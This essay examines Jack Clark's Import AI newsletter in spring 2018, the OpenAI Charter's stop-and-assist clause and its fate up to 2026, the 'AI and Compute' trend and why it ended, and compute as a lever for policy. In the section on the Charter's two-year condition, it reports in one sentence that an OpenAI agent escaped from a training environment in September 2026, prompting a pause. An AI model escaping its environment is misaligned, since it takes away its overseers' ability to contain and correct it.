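# Import AI, April to June 2018: the OpenAI Charter, "AI and Compute", Project Maven and Google's AI Principles

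## The newsletter in spring 2018: its author, its form and what it covered

Import AI is a weekly newsletter on artificial intelligence research and policy, which Jack Clark, a former technology journalist, began in 2016. Clark published issues #88 to #100 between April and June 2018. In the same months OpenAI, the non-profit research company where he then worked, published a Charter on how it planned to develop very advanced AI, and later "AI and Compute", an analysis of how fast the amount of computing used in the largest AI experiments was growing. Google employees were protesting against their company's part in Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that uses AI to analyse drone video, and in June Google published a set of AI Principles. All four came up repeatedly in later arguments about AI governance. In Import AI, Clark gave the AI Principles a full item and the Charter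 a single sentence, and did not cover "AI and Compute".

Most of the AI systems in the newsletter are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable values called parameters. Each version of a model comes from one training run, in which developers fit the parameters to data or to experience in a simulated world. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a system or run it afterwards. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, but the OpenAI Charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

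### Clark and his employer

Clark was a technology journalist before he joined OpenAI. He has described himself, half-jokingly, as "the world's only distributed systems reporter" at The Register, a technology news site, and then the world's only neural network reporter at Bloomberg. He told Import AI's readers that he was joining OpenAI as strategy and communications director, a job that "basically entails explaining AI to the world", and that he would keep writing the newsletter in his spare time. He still held that title in spring 2018. He later became OpenAI's policy director and then co-founded Anthropic, which now competes with OpenAI.

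More than ten thousand experts read the newsletter, according to the biography that the U.S. House of Representatives (2018) published when Clark testified there in April. The OECD's *Jack Clark*, a speaker's page from his Anthropic years, gives a figure of more than 25,000 readers. Both figures presumably come from Clark.

OpenAI was paying Clark to explain AI to journalists and regulators while he wrote to an expert audience under his own name, which was a clear conflict of interest. A reader cannot tell whether Clark included an OpenAI result because it was important or because publicizing it was his job, and it is just as hard to tell why he left one out. The same conflict affects his coverage of OpenAI's rivals Google and Facebook, which he wrote about nearly every week.

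Clark handled news from his employer, OpenAI, mainly by putting it in a separate section near the end, "OpenAI Bits & Pieces", which ran in seven of the thirteen issues. There he wrote "we" instead of "they", and mostly gave a short description and a link to the company's blog. In *Import AI #99*, he gave two sentences to the OpenAI work that introduced the first GPT language model. The most open of these entries, in #93, covered a proposal to make AI systems safer by having them debate each other. In it, he referred readers to an article with outside researchers' views and quoted a colleague who welcomed the article's scepticism.

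This kind of labelling has some value because it lets readers discount what they are reading. Even so, Clark did not criticise OpenAI in any of the quarter's items about it. In #97 and #98 he scolded other researchers for ignoring how people might abuse their work, but he did not raise the question a week later in the two sentences on OpenAI's language model.

### One issue taken apart

Issue #100 of *Import AI*, dated 25 June, is fairly typical. Its headline combines three of the stories inside. Clark (2018) ran six items of his own, followed by two on policy by another writer, two on OpenAI and a piece of fiction.

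For example, the item on Baidu, the Chinese search company, opens with a headline and then a teaser between ellipses ("Want to pay computers to do your AI research for you?"). Clark then explained that Baidu's researchers had built a system that designs neural networks by modifying existing ones. One network changes another's settings, or inserts and removes whole layers, and the system evaluates the modified network. Under "Results" he reported that accuracy rose from roughly 91% to 95% on a standard image test, and that the method was less convincing at recognising spoken keywords. Clark put his opinions under "Why it matters", and in this item he predicted that AI researchers would try to automate larger and larger chunks of their own jobs. "Read more" links to the paper.

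He did not always use these labels. When he covered DensePose, a Facebook system that fits 3D body models to ordinary photographs, he replaced "Why it matters" with "Omni-use", his word for technology with both harmless and harmful uses, usually called "dual-use". He thought aid groups might use DensePose to understand conflicts and others might use it for invasive surveillance.

Each issue closes with Tech Tales, a short science-fiction story. In the story in #100, an ageing billionaire fills a castle with AI systems that must argue with one another for access to its sensors. Clark listed his inspirations underneath, beginning with "The Debate Game", evidently the OpenAI safety proposal from #93. His work at OpenAI also influenced the newsletter outside the section devoted to it.

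### Thirteen issues and a second writer

In #96 Matthew van der Merwe, whom Clark introduced only as a reader, began writing a section called "AI Policy", which Clark lightly edited. Until then the newsletter's governance coverage had focused heavily on government strategies. The new section gave space to public opinion and organised protest. Its first instalment included a poll by the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, in which 42% of adults supported government regulation of AI and 17% opposed it. It also covered the American Civil Liberties Union's objection to police use of Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition software. The section shrank to one item in #98 and did not appear in #99.

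Having a second writer also eased the conflict of interest a little. Clark was the communications director of another AI company, but van der Merwe wrote the quarter's first proper report on Maven, in #97, though Clark inserted a signed aside.

The dates in the table below are a week apart. Clark's *Import AI* #90 (2018) came out on Monday 16 April, #100 ten weeks later, and Clark's *Import AI* #101 (2018) on Monday 2 July. Dates marked "about" assume that the newsletter came out every Monday in between. Some issues may have come out a day late, since Clark's *Import AI #97* (2018) is dated a Tuesday, as is a repost of #96 titled Import AI (2018).

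| Issue | Date in 2018 | Main governance item | Room for the four matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| #88 | about 2 April | France's AI strategy | none |
| #89 | about 9 April | The history of Chinese technology policy | none |
| #90 | 16 April | A proposal to make peer reviewers weigh harms | Charter: one sentence and a link |
| #91 | about 23 April | A pact between 25 European countries | none |
| #92 | about 30 April | House of Lords report on AI | none |
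| #93 | about 7 May | A survey of AGI safety research | none |
| #94 | about 14 May | Backlash against Duplex, Google's telephone assistant | none |
| #95 | about 21 May | White House select committee on AI | none |
| #96 | 28 or 29 May | Police use of Amazon's Rekognition | Maven: an aside in brackets |
| #97 | 5 June | Google's decision not to renew its Maven contract | Maven: one item |
| #98 | about 11 June | Google's AI Principles | AI Principles: a full item |
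| #99 | about 18 June | The European Commission's 52 AI advisers | none |
| #100 | 25 June | Staff and shareholder letters to Microsoft and Amazon | Maven: a precedent in two items |

The table is some evidence against the simplest worry about Clark's position, that he used the newsletter to promote his employer's policy work. Import AI gave the OpenAI Charter one sentence and skipped "AI and Compute". Issues #95 and #96, the most likely places for that analysis, have no OpenAI section. The newsletter is therefore a poor guide to what OpenAI did that spring, though a better one to what governments did.

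### National strategies

Clark began the quarter in *Import AI* with France's national AI strategy, drawn up by Cédric Villani, a mathematician turned politician. Under it, France would specialise in healthcare, the environment, transport and defence, build a supercomputer for AI researchers and create a national ethics committee. President Emmanuel Macron told Wired that European countries had to pool their resources to avoid being crushed between the United States and China. He also said he was "dead against" weapons in which a machine makes the decision to kill.

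Clark took much the same view of Europe's position. When 25 European countries signed a letter on AI cooperation, he called it only a good-faith promise to coordinate in #91, but thought its reasoning was sound. China and the United States each have hundreds of millions of people writing in one language, and money for national research programmes. Clark argued that European countries that did not cooperate would end up without major AI companies, as had happened in cloud computing.

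In #92 Clark reported on a House of Lords committee's report about AI in Britain, which ran to almost two hundred pages. He summarised it at length without offering an opinion. The committee wanted the government to replace any European research funding lost through Brexit, and to hold a global summit in London by the end of 2019 on a common framework for ethical AI. It also drafted a five-point code, the last point of which would deny AI any autonomous power to "hurt, destroy or deceive human beings".

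Clark was more willing to judge the United States, his adopted country. The White House had chosen to set up a select committee of senior research officials and to regulate very little. Michael Kratsios, the deputy chief technology officer, said that the administration was "not in the business of conquering imaginary beasts". Clark wrote in #95 that it remained to be seen whether leaving most AI development to private companies was the best choice. He was particularly worried about education, because industry was hiring away many of the most creative professors just as student numbers boomed. The same issue has an item on John Delaney, a Democratic congressman who wanted a proper national strategy and pointed to France, China and the EU.

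In #98, van der Merwe summarised a discussion paper from India. The paper identified five areas, including farming and education, where AI would need state support as well as private money. It proposed one tier of centres for academic research and another for development and deployment.

By #100 Clark had a name for the trend, "AI Nationalism", from an essay of that title by the entrepreneur Ian Hogarth. He expected many governments to take up some version of it. This coverage hardly mentioned AGI. Researchers at the Australian National University, whose survey of AGI safety work Clark had summarised in #93, wrote, "It could be said that public policy on AGI does not exist".

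### Misuse, norms and the testimony to Congress

When Clark argued a case of his own, it was usually about researchers. His sharpest complaint, in #97, concerned *Deep Video Portraits*, a method for transferring one person's head movements, expressions and gaze onto video of somebody else. The researchers demonstrated it by putting Barack Obama's expressions on Vladimir Putin's face, yet under "applications" they discussed uses such as dubbing films. Clark called this "an astonishing absence of consideration". The following week he turned to a drone system meant to spot people punching, stabbing or strangling one another in a crowd. He doubted that it would work outside its training data, about 2,000 images of people overacting violence for the camera. But the researchers planned to try it at a music festival in India, and their paper didn't discuss how a repressive government might use it.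 Clark wrote that researchers should address these questions in the work itself, before public criticism forces them to.

He asked for discussion but did not call for restraint. In the item on *Deep Video Portraits*, he conceded that controlling the spread of such methods would be extremely difficult and might harm useful science. When a group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the professional body for computer scientists, proposed a stronger measure, he objected.

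The ACM group wanted to work through peer review, the process by which other researchers vet papers and grant applications. Authors would have to set out the likely harms of their work along with its benefits. For example, a proposal to automate a common task would have to discuss the people who do that task for a living. If applicants could not make a reasonable case for a net benefit, even allowing for future research and policy, the group said reviewers should advise against funding. In #90, Clark called this last step "an acutely dangerous path", arguing that "forbidden" research creates more problems than it solves.

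The objection is weaker than it sounds, because the ACM group was writing about public funding, and refusing to fund a project is quite different from forbidding it. The group pointed out that no researcher is entitled to public money. The difference is smaller in fields where nearly everyone depends on grants. Reviewers would also have to predict the net effect of research that nobody has done yet, which seems to me the better reason for caution, though Clark did not give it.

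Two days after that issue, on 18 April, he set out his alternative before a subcommittee of the House of Representatives. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2018) argued that traditional control regimes do not seem to fit AI, because it is software that spreads easily, runs on ordinary hardware and has developers all over the world. He proposed that government help change developers' norms, so that they "think twice" before releasing something that others could trivially repurpose, and look at their own work as an attacker would. Once the community had settled on such conventions, legislators could use them as templates for law.

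As proof that norms work, Clark pointed to research on bias, where exposing a system's prejudices had usually led its operators to make real changes. In those cases, outsiders found a fault in a product and its owner fixed it. That is somewhat different from developers holding back their own work, so it is little evidence of whether they will.

He argued for measuring AI because self-driving car companies kept their performance figures secret, robotics had no standard test environments, and nobody had much information on where governments and companies were already using AI. He suggested making one agency, perhaps the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the main measurer of AI. He also raised the idea of reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which had written more than 700 reports for Congress between 1972 and 1995. He reasoned that if more officials measured AI, more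 of them would understand it well enough to make policy. He also asked for more funded doctoral places. Berkeley received 474 applications for AI doctorates in 2011 and admitted 13 students. In 2018 it received 2,229 and admitted 46.

The last norm Clark proposed was that it should become easier and more acceptable for private companies to commit publicly to standards that match the technology's impact. He attached the full OpenAI Charter as an example.

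## The OpenAI Charter: what it promised and how it has held

OpenAI published its Charter on 9 April 2018, nine days before Clark attached it to his testimony. The text takes about two minutes to read and sets out principles for carrying out OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Outsiders can check whether OpenAI has kept some of its promises, but even a sympathetic judge would struggle to apply the others.

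### What OpenAI committed itself to

OpenAI defined AGI by the work it can do, which avoids the question of whether a machine can think or feel. But it did not say how to measure whether a system outperforms humans at "most economically valuable work". A system that did nearly all office work better than people but could not lay bricks might or might not qualify, depending on how one measures the value of work. OpenAI also wrote that it would consider its mission fulfilled if it helped someone else build safe AGI.

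The Charter groups its commitments under four headings. Under "Broadly distributed benefits", OpenAI promised to use any influence it gained over AGI's deployment for the good of all, and to avoid enabling uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It said its primary fiduciary duty, the kind a trustee owes a beneficiary, was to humanity. It also said it would need a lot of money, and promised to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders.

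The Charter's "Long-term safety" section commits OpenAI to doing the research needed to make AGI safe and to getting other developers to use that research. It also contains the stop-and-assist clause, a promise to stop competing with a rival that gets close to AGI first and to help it.

Under "Technical leadership", OpenAI argued that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI, because advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. This is in tension with its worry about a race, because each advance by OpenAI gives its rivals a reason to hurry. The position still has some logic, since a company without strong models has little to give up when it promises to stop competing.

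The last heading, "Cooperative orientation", covers working with other institutions and providing public goods, which in 2018 included publishing most of OpenAI's research. OpenAI expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing", and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. Because the Charter forecast this change, OpenAI could publish less without breaking the Charter's commitment, provided safety and security were the real reasons.

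### The stop-and-assist clause

OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and assist it. Adding the runner-up's staff and computers to the leading project would increase its lead, and a project with no close rival can spend months on testing.

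OpenAI left nearly every term open. It did not say whose values the project must share, or whether it would judge a project safety-conscious by its test results, its record of delaying risky releases or its reputation among OpenAI's researchers. Its one example of "close" was "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", which it called a typical triggering condition, so other conditions might also count. It said it would settle the details in case-by-case agreements.

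The Charter names no judge, sets no dates for reviewing rivals' progress and includes no penalty, so nothing happens unless someone at OpenAI raises the question. In October 2025, OpenAI accepted a stricter arrangement in a commercial contract with Microsoft, its biggest corporate backer, under which an independent panel would check any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI.

Suppose a rival lab announces a 60% chance of building AGI within two years. That fits OpenAI's example, but OpenAI first has to decide whether to believe the estimate. The rival might exaggerate to attract investors or, because of the clause, to get a competitor to withdraw. To check the figure, OpenAI would need to see the rival's unreleased models and research plans. If OpenAI's own researchers put the odds at 30%, it has no obligation to the rival under the example.

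If OpenAI accepts the 60% figure, its leaders have to decide whether the rival is safety-conscious enough. If they say yes, they stand to lose their products and much of the value of their shares. They could say no without being dishonest, because a competitor can sincerely regard almost any security lapse or rushed release as disqualifying.

The words "before we do" are a bigger problem. If OpenAI puts its own chances at 55%, it can say that it is close too, and two well-matched labs could keep competing until one of them succeeded. The clause is easiest to apply when OpenAI is far behind, but that is also when its withdrawal would do least to reduce competition. It is unclear whether the clause applies in a near tie, where the danger OpenAI described is greatest.

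If OpenAI decided to go ahead anyway, the two companies would have to agree on what assistance means, which might be money, computing capacity, staff or safety research. European competition law prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition. Joint research is most likely to violate it when both companies could have developed the product alone, are close to launching it and have few other serious competitors. The clause would probably apply in much the same circumstances. A decision OpenAI made on its own would not be prohibited, so its safest course would be to move its researchers to safety work and publish the results. That would satisfy "stop competing" but provide little assistance. If a third, careless lab were a few months behind, the leader would still be in a race with it.

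*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), which quotes the clause, describes concern inside the leading labs that working together could attract antitrust regulators. In September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that they had agreed to slow AI down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. The suit may well fail, but a published promise to stop competing with a rival is the sort of statement that such plaintiffs look for.

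### Reception in 2018

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, welcomed the Charter in his Alignment Newsletter. He took it as a sign that the important developers could cooperate and avoid a race, and he considered the stop-and-assist clause the key passage. That was optimistic, given that only one developer had promised anything. Clark, an OpenAI employee, gave no opinion in his one-sentence notice.

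The press was more doubtful, though not hostile. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) noted that many people regarded AGI as science fiction, and that even those who believed in it thought it too early to worry. OpenAI had partly answered this in the Charter, where it admitted that the timeline was uncertain and said it expected AI to affect society broadly before AGI arrived. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever told the site that there was little precedent for an organisation trying to make the long-term impact of AI go well. He added that OpenAI had worked with other institutions so that the principles "felt right not just to us".

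The article reported that OpenAI would back off if another company seemed to be on the verge of AGI, but left out the requirement that the other project be value-aligned and safety-conscious. Without that requirement the promise would be reckless, because OpenAI would have to back off for any company that seemed close. The writer also took comfort in OpenAI being a non-profit that did not have to please shareholders, but eleven months later OpenAI had investors.

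### Publishing less

The forecast about publishing came true quickly. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but at first released only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce misleading text. The announcement cited the Charter's sentence on publishing. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model in November.

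Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, now calls the fear "a misplaced worry", but credits it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment, its practice of releasing systems step by step so that society can adjust to each one. GPT-2 is still the clearest case of OpenAI doing what it had said it would, for the reason it had given.

In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, its training data and the amount of compute used to train it, a quantity OpenAI had tracked across the industry in 2018. It cited the safety implications and "the competitive landscape", though the Charter does not give competition as a reason for withholding information.

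### Money and control

In March 2019 OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" subsidiary. Its first investors could earn at most 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to the non-profit. Investors and employees had to sign agreements that put the company's obligation to the Charter ahead of their own financial stakes, which gave the Charter more legal weight than a web page normally has. OpenAI had warned in 2018 that it would need "substantial resources", so raising money did not in itself break the Charter.

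OpenAI explained the move in court in spring 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company went to trial. Its lawyers argued that it had needed the subsidiary to compete with Google's DeepMind and recruit elite researchers, according to Parameter's *Elon Musk claims ownership of OpenAI vision in $150B legal battle*. Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports.

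Musk wanted as much as $134 billion in damages, the removal of Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and a reversal of the for-profit conversion, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI's Other Leaders*. The jury sided with OpenAI in less than two hours, and Musk said he would appeal. OpenAI argued that Musk had known about the for-profit plans, had supported them and had sued too late, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). A verdict on those grounds is little evidence of whether OpenAI kept its founding promises.

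In October 2025, in the conversion that Musk wanted to undo, OpenAI dropped the profit cap and turned its business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept formal control. OpenAI estimates the foundation's endowment at about $130 billion, and the company as a whole was valued at over $500 billion, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who had negotiated conditions for the change, predicted that "safety will be prioritized".

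OpenAI's record looks weakest on conflicts of interest. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), which campaigners published a year after the conversion, points out that nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to control. Altman has personal stakes worth over $2 billion in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI. About two months after the agreement with Bonta, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip company in which Altman, Brockman and another director held shares. The campaigners are hostile to OpenAI, but board membership is public record and the figure for Altman's stakes comes from a court filing. This doesn't prove that anybody put private gain first, but OpenAI had promised to minimise such conflicts and could have appointed more than two independent directors.

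Other evidence against OpenAI is weaker than its critics suggest. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) highlighted the removal of the word "safely", and *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) traced the change to the 2024 version, which cut several sentences to one about AGI benefiting all of humanity. That sentence is nearly identical to the mission in the 2018 Charter, where "safe" appears only in the next sentence. The campaigners also count four safety teams that OpenAI dissolved in about two years. That is more worrying, though dissolving a team does not always end its research.

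### New principles without the clause

On 26 April 2026 Altman published five new principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. They keep some of the Charter, including its concern about concentrated power. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* noted that OpenAI now gave much more weight to economic benefits than it had in 2018.

The stop-and-assist clause is missing. The closest provision, under "resilience", is an expectation that OpenAI will at times need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is much weaker, because OpenAI would work with its rivals for a while and then carry on, whereas in 2018 it promised to give up its own attempt.

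Altman also promised to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but did not mention the Charter or explain what had become of the clause. In a policy agenda of 3 June, OpenAI (2026) said the five principles guide its work. The Charter was still on its website that month, with the clause intact. OpenAI may regard both documents as in force, or it may have stopped using the Charter without taking it down. Either way, it has not kept its new promise of transparency on this point.

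### Whether the two-year condition applies now

In 2018 a better-than-even chance of AGI within two years seemed remote. The "Q3.5 Timelines Update", published in November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, less than fourteen months away. That is a higher bar than OpenAI's bar for AGI, at least setting aside physical work. On these numbers, AGI in the Charter's sense is probably more likely than not by late 2028.

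Those odds are for the whole industry, though, while the clause concerns a single project. If there were a 70% chance that anyone would succeed and three labs were equally likely to be first, each would have about a 23% chance of being first, and none would meet the condition. But if "success" means building AGI at all, first or not, all three could meet it at once. Whether the forecast could trigger the clause therefore depends on the meaning of "success", which OpenAI never specified.

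OpenAI does not appear to have said publicly that any rival meets the condition, or that it is checking. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* first reported that in October 2026 Altman told employees about three ways the industry might develop AI safely. 龙玥's Chinese summary of that report, *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”* (2026), has more detail. Altman preferred an international regulator modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Another option was to merge the main labs or pool their output, which is fairly close to what OpenAI had promised in 2018. But he said that both would require large-scale coordination, and that for now OpenAI could not give ground in the competition. His last option, which he called obviously bad, was for one company to take away everyone else's computing power. Some employees took this as a veiled criticism of Anthropic. If they were right,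 OpenAI might not accept its closest rival as "value-aligned".

Anthropic has some claim to be safety-conscious. On 30 November Amodei announced that it was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. OpenAI has made sacrifices too. In September it paused training and testing of its most capable models after one of its agents escaped from a training environment, and it said the pause came "at a real competitive cost", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The same article reports that Altman and Brockman published a proposal on 30 November for all the labs to accept shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and to prove that they have enough safeguards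 before passing each limit.

The proposal addresses the same fear as the stop-and-assist clause, but it does not require any lab to stop competing. OpenAI argued that shared rules would keep cautious labs from being left behind. It did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs complied, or what would happen to labs that did not.

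## "AI and Compute": the measurement, its errors and its use in policy

Five weeks after the Charter, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then researchers at OpenAI, reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012 and had grown more than 300,000-fold. Their post, OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), was accurate about the years it covered, but the trend ended almost immediately afterwards. Several governments now use the post's unit of measurement, the number of operations used to train a model, to regulate AI.

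### How OpenAI made the estimates

Amodei and Hernandez named algorithms, data and compute as the three drivers of AI progress, and chose to measure compute because it is the easiest to count. They counted the operations used to train a single model, rather than chip speed or data centre size, because they thought this number was most likely to track how powerful the best models are. Their unit was the petaflop/s-day, which is 10^15 operations a second for a day, or roughly 10^20 operations in total.

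"AI and Compute" plots 15 systems. The earliest is AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the boom in neural networks, and the latest are AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, two game-playing programs that DeepMind built in 2017. OpenAI chose results that were fairly well known, used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough published detail to estimate it. At least one choice is odd, because DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games, used only about 1/200 as much compute as AlexNet.

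When a paper described the model fully, they counted the operations. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their speed, the training time and the utilisation, meaning the share of a chip's theoretical speed that it reaches in practice. They usually assumed 33%. AlexNet's developers had reported five to six days of training on two graphics chips (GPUs), each capable of 0.00158 petaflop/s, which gives:

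2 chips × 0.00158 petaflop/s × 5.5 days × 0.33 ≈ 0.0057 petaflop/s-days

They could also count AlexNet's operations. The developers had run 1.2 million images through the network 90 times, at about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps per image. Each step is two operations, and the total triples because training also requires a backward pass to adjust the parameters:

1.2 million × 90 × 0.75 billion × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10^17 operations ≈ 0.0056 petaflop/s-days

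OpenAI's printed results, 0.0058 and 0.0054, differ slightly, but Amodei and Hernandez only aimed to be right within a factor of two or three. Their estimate for Google's translation system was less precise than that. They had details of a research version, knew that the production version had taken between 10 and 100 times as much compute, and multiplied by about 32, the geometric mean. Errors of this size hardly matter in a trend that covers more than five orders of magnitude. A bigger problem is that the appendix has no worked estimate for AlphaGo Zero, the system at the top of the 300,000-fold increase.

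The appendix also lists important results that needed little compute. One is the transformer, the network design behind nearly all later language models. Google researchers introduced it in June 2017 using 0.089 petaflop/s-days, and AlphaGo Zero used about 20,000 times as much that year. Compute was already a poor guide to which research would matter most, although later developers used enormous amounts of it on transformers.

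### Checking the headline

The headline growth figures in "AI and Compute" are consistent with its dates. A 300,000-fold increase is about 18.2 doublings, which take about 62 months at 3.4 months each. AlphaGo Zero came out 61 months after AlexNet won its image-recognition contest in autumn 2012.

The first version of OpenAI's post had slightly different numbers. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), published a day after the post, quotes a doubling time of 3.5 months for AI compute and 18 months for Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. At that rate, Moore's law would have produced a 12-fold increase. OpenAI later changed these figures to 3.4 months, two years and 7-fold. The change to the Moore's law figures made the growth in AI compute look more exceptional without any new data on AI.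 AI compute had outgrown Moore's law by a factor of 25,000 in the original version and about 43,000 in the corrected one.

In 2019 Girish Sastry and colleagues at OpenAI added systems going back to the perceptron of 1959. They found that training compute doubled about every two years until 2012, roughly in line with Moore's law. These older estimates are accurate only to within an order of magnitude, but they show no sign of the "AI winters", the periods when funding and interest collapsed. This suggests that researchers used whatever computers they could get.

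### Why the trend could not last

Chips got faster after 2012, but most of the growth in compute came from researchers using more of them at once and being willing to pay for it, so cost was the obvious limit. *On AI and Compute*, a 2019 blog post, says the doubling time seemed at first like evidence that powerful AI was closer than expected. Ryan Carey, a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, had already asked who would pay for the growth to continue.

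Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, started from an experiment costing about $10 million, roughly the cost of AlphaGo Zero. The largest experiments were growing tenfold a year, while the price of computation fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years. Carey calculated that the cost of the largest experiment would therefore rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. A company willing to spend $20 billion on one experiment could sustain this growth for about 3.5 to 4.5 years. The US government could sustain it for five or six years if it spent 1% of GDP, as it had at the peak of the Manhattan Project. Chips a thousand times cheaper would add three or four years.

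Carey's formula mistakenly uses the number of years per tenfold increase instead of the number of tenfold increases per year. Correcting this moves the limits a few months earlier, but the argument still holds.

Greg Brockman of OpenAI had told a House committee that he expected the trend to continue for five years on existing hardware technology, which Carey called a bold prediction. Amodei and Hernandez had been more careful, writing only that it would be a mistake to be confident the trend would stop in the short term.

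The trend ended long before spending reached Carey's limits. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) summarises an analysis by Alex Lyzhov, which found that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. At the rate reported in 2018, it would have taken about 550 times as much. By the rough estimates available, GPT-3 was also cheaper to train than AlphaGo Zero.

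Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 systems, far more than OpenAI's 15. Over the period OpenAI studied, they found a doubling time of 3.7 months (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 6.2), close to the original figure. For 2012 to 2022, it was 5.7 months. They favor the explanation that a few rich companies began training unusually large models in late 2015. OpenAI's trend line was steep because it ran from ordinary systems up to these larger ones. After that shift, the compute used to train the large models doubled only about every ten months.

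This explanation fits the later data, but the researchers separated the flagships from the other systems by eye and then chose a statistical cut-off to match. Their main estimate used only 16 flagships, and the confidence interval for the doubling time runs from about 8 to 17 months. Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, also concluded in 2022 that the old rate was unsustainable. They cited chip supply and engineering difficulties as well as cost, and thought a slowdown might already have begun.

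The 2018 trend, extended to the present, would have failed badly as a forecast. Carey gives AlphaGo Zero's compute as 1,860 petaflop/s-days, or 1.6 × 10^23 operations. The 110 months from October 2017 to December 2026 allow about 32 doublings, which would bring the largest training run to around 9 × 10^32 operations. Even with the faster of Carey's two rates of price decline, that run would cost about $280 trillion, more than twice the world's annual economic output.

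Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI compute, estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train, among the largest runs for which it had published an estimate. Even if some lab has since done a run a hundred times larger, the extrapolation is still more than 10,000 times too high. A ten-month doubling time comes much closer. It gives about 3 × 10^26 operations for the end of 2026 when starting from AlphaGo Zero, and about 5 × 10^25 when starting from the flagship trend line in early 2022.

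Chip supply alone would rule out a return to the old growth rate of more than elevenfold a year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts recent growth in AI computing capacity at 2.6-fold a year, so training runs growing at the old rate would soon need every AI chip in the world.

### What Clark wrote about computing power

OpenAI thanked Clark for his help with the post, so he knew about it, but he did not mention it in Import AI. He did write about compute several times that quarter.

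In #89 Clark covered a blog post on whether GPUs could make up for the stagnation of ordinary processors. He thought they might, because a neural network's calculations are simple and can run in parallel, so developers can link many chips together. He expected this to allow larger models and more automated searches for good network designs. Five weeks later, Amodei and Hernandez gave much the same explanation for the trend.

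The same issue covers SenseTime, a Chinese face recognition company that had just raised $600 million. The company planned to build at least five supercomputers, eventually to process 100,000 live camera feeds at once. Clark labelled this part of the item "Strategic compute". The label was good, but the machines were mostly for running a surveillance service, a kind of computing that OpenAI's analysis left out.

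In #92, Clark thought it significant that Google co-founder Sergey Brin had used his annual letter to discuss AI, the growth of compute and safety, but said little about what Brin had written on them. The issue's results from DAWNBench, a Stanford-led contest for fast and cheap training, are more useful. Google had trained an image classifier to 93% accuracy for $49.30 of cloud computing. Fast.ai, a much smaller group, came third on cost at $72.53. The price of matching an earlier result was falling even as the largest experiments grew.

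Clark came closest to the subject of "AI and Compute" in #96, less than two weeks after OpenAI published it. Google had tested 13 image models on 12 tasks to see how well their skills transferred, a type of large, costly experiment he called "Big Empiricism". He thought the study supported the view that AI science was "bifurcating", with many organisations doing basic research and a few, mostly wealthy, studying questions that need very large computers. He didn't cite OpenAI's graph, which would have been the obvious evidence for this view.

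### From counting compute to controlling it

The idea of using compute as a tool of policy predates OpenAI's analysis. Tim Hwang, who worked on the ethics and governance of AI, published *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* two months earlier, in March 2018. Hwang examined how chip designs and supply chains affect who can develop AI and where they can use it. The US government was already licensing exports of fast computers according to their theoretical speed in the 1990s, and it had to keep raising the limits as ordinary machines caught up.

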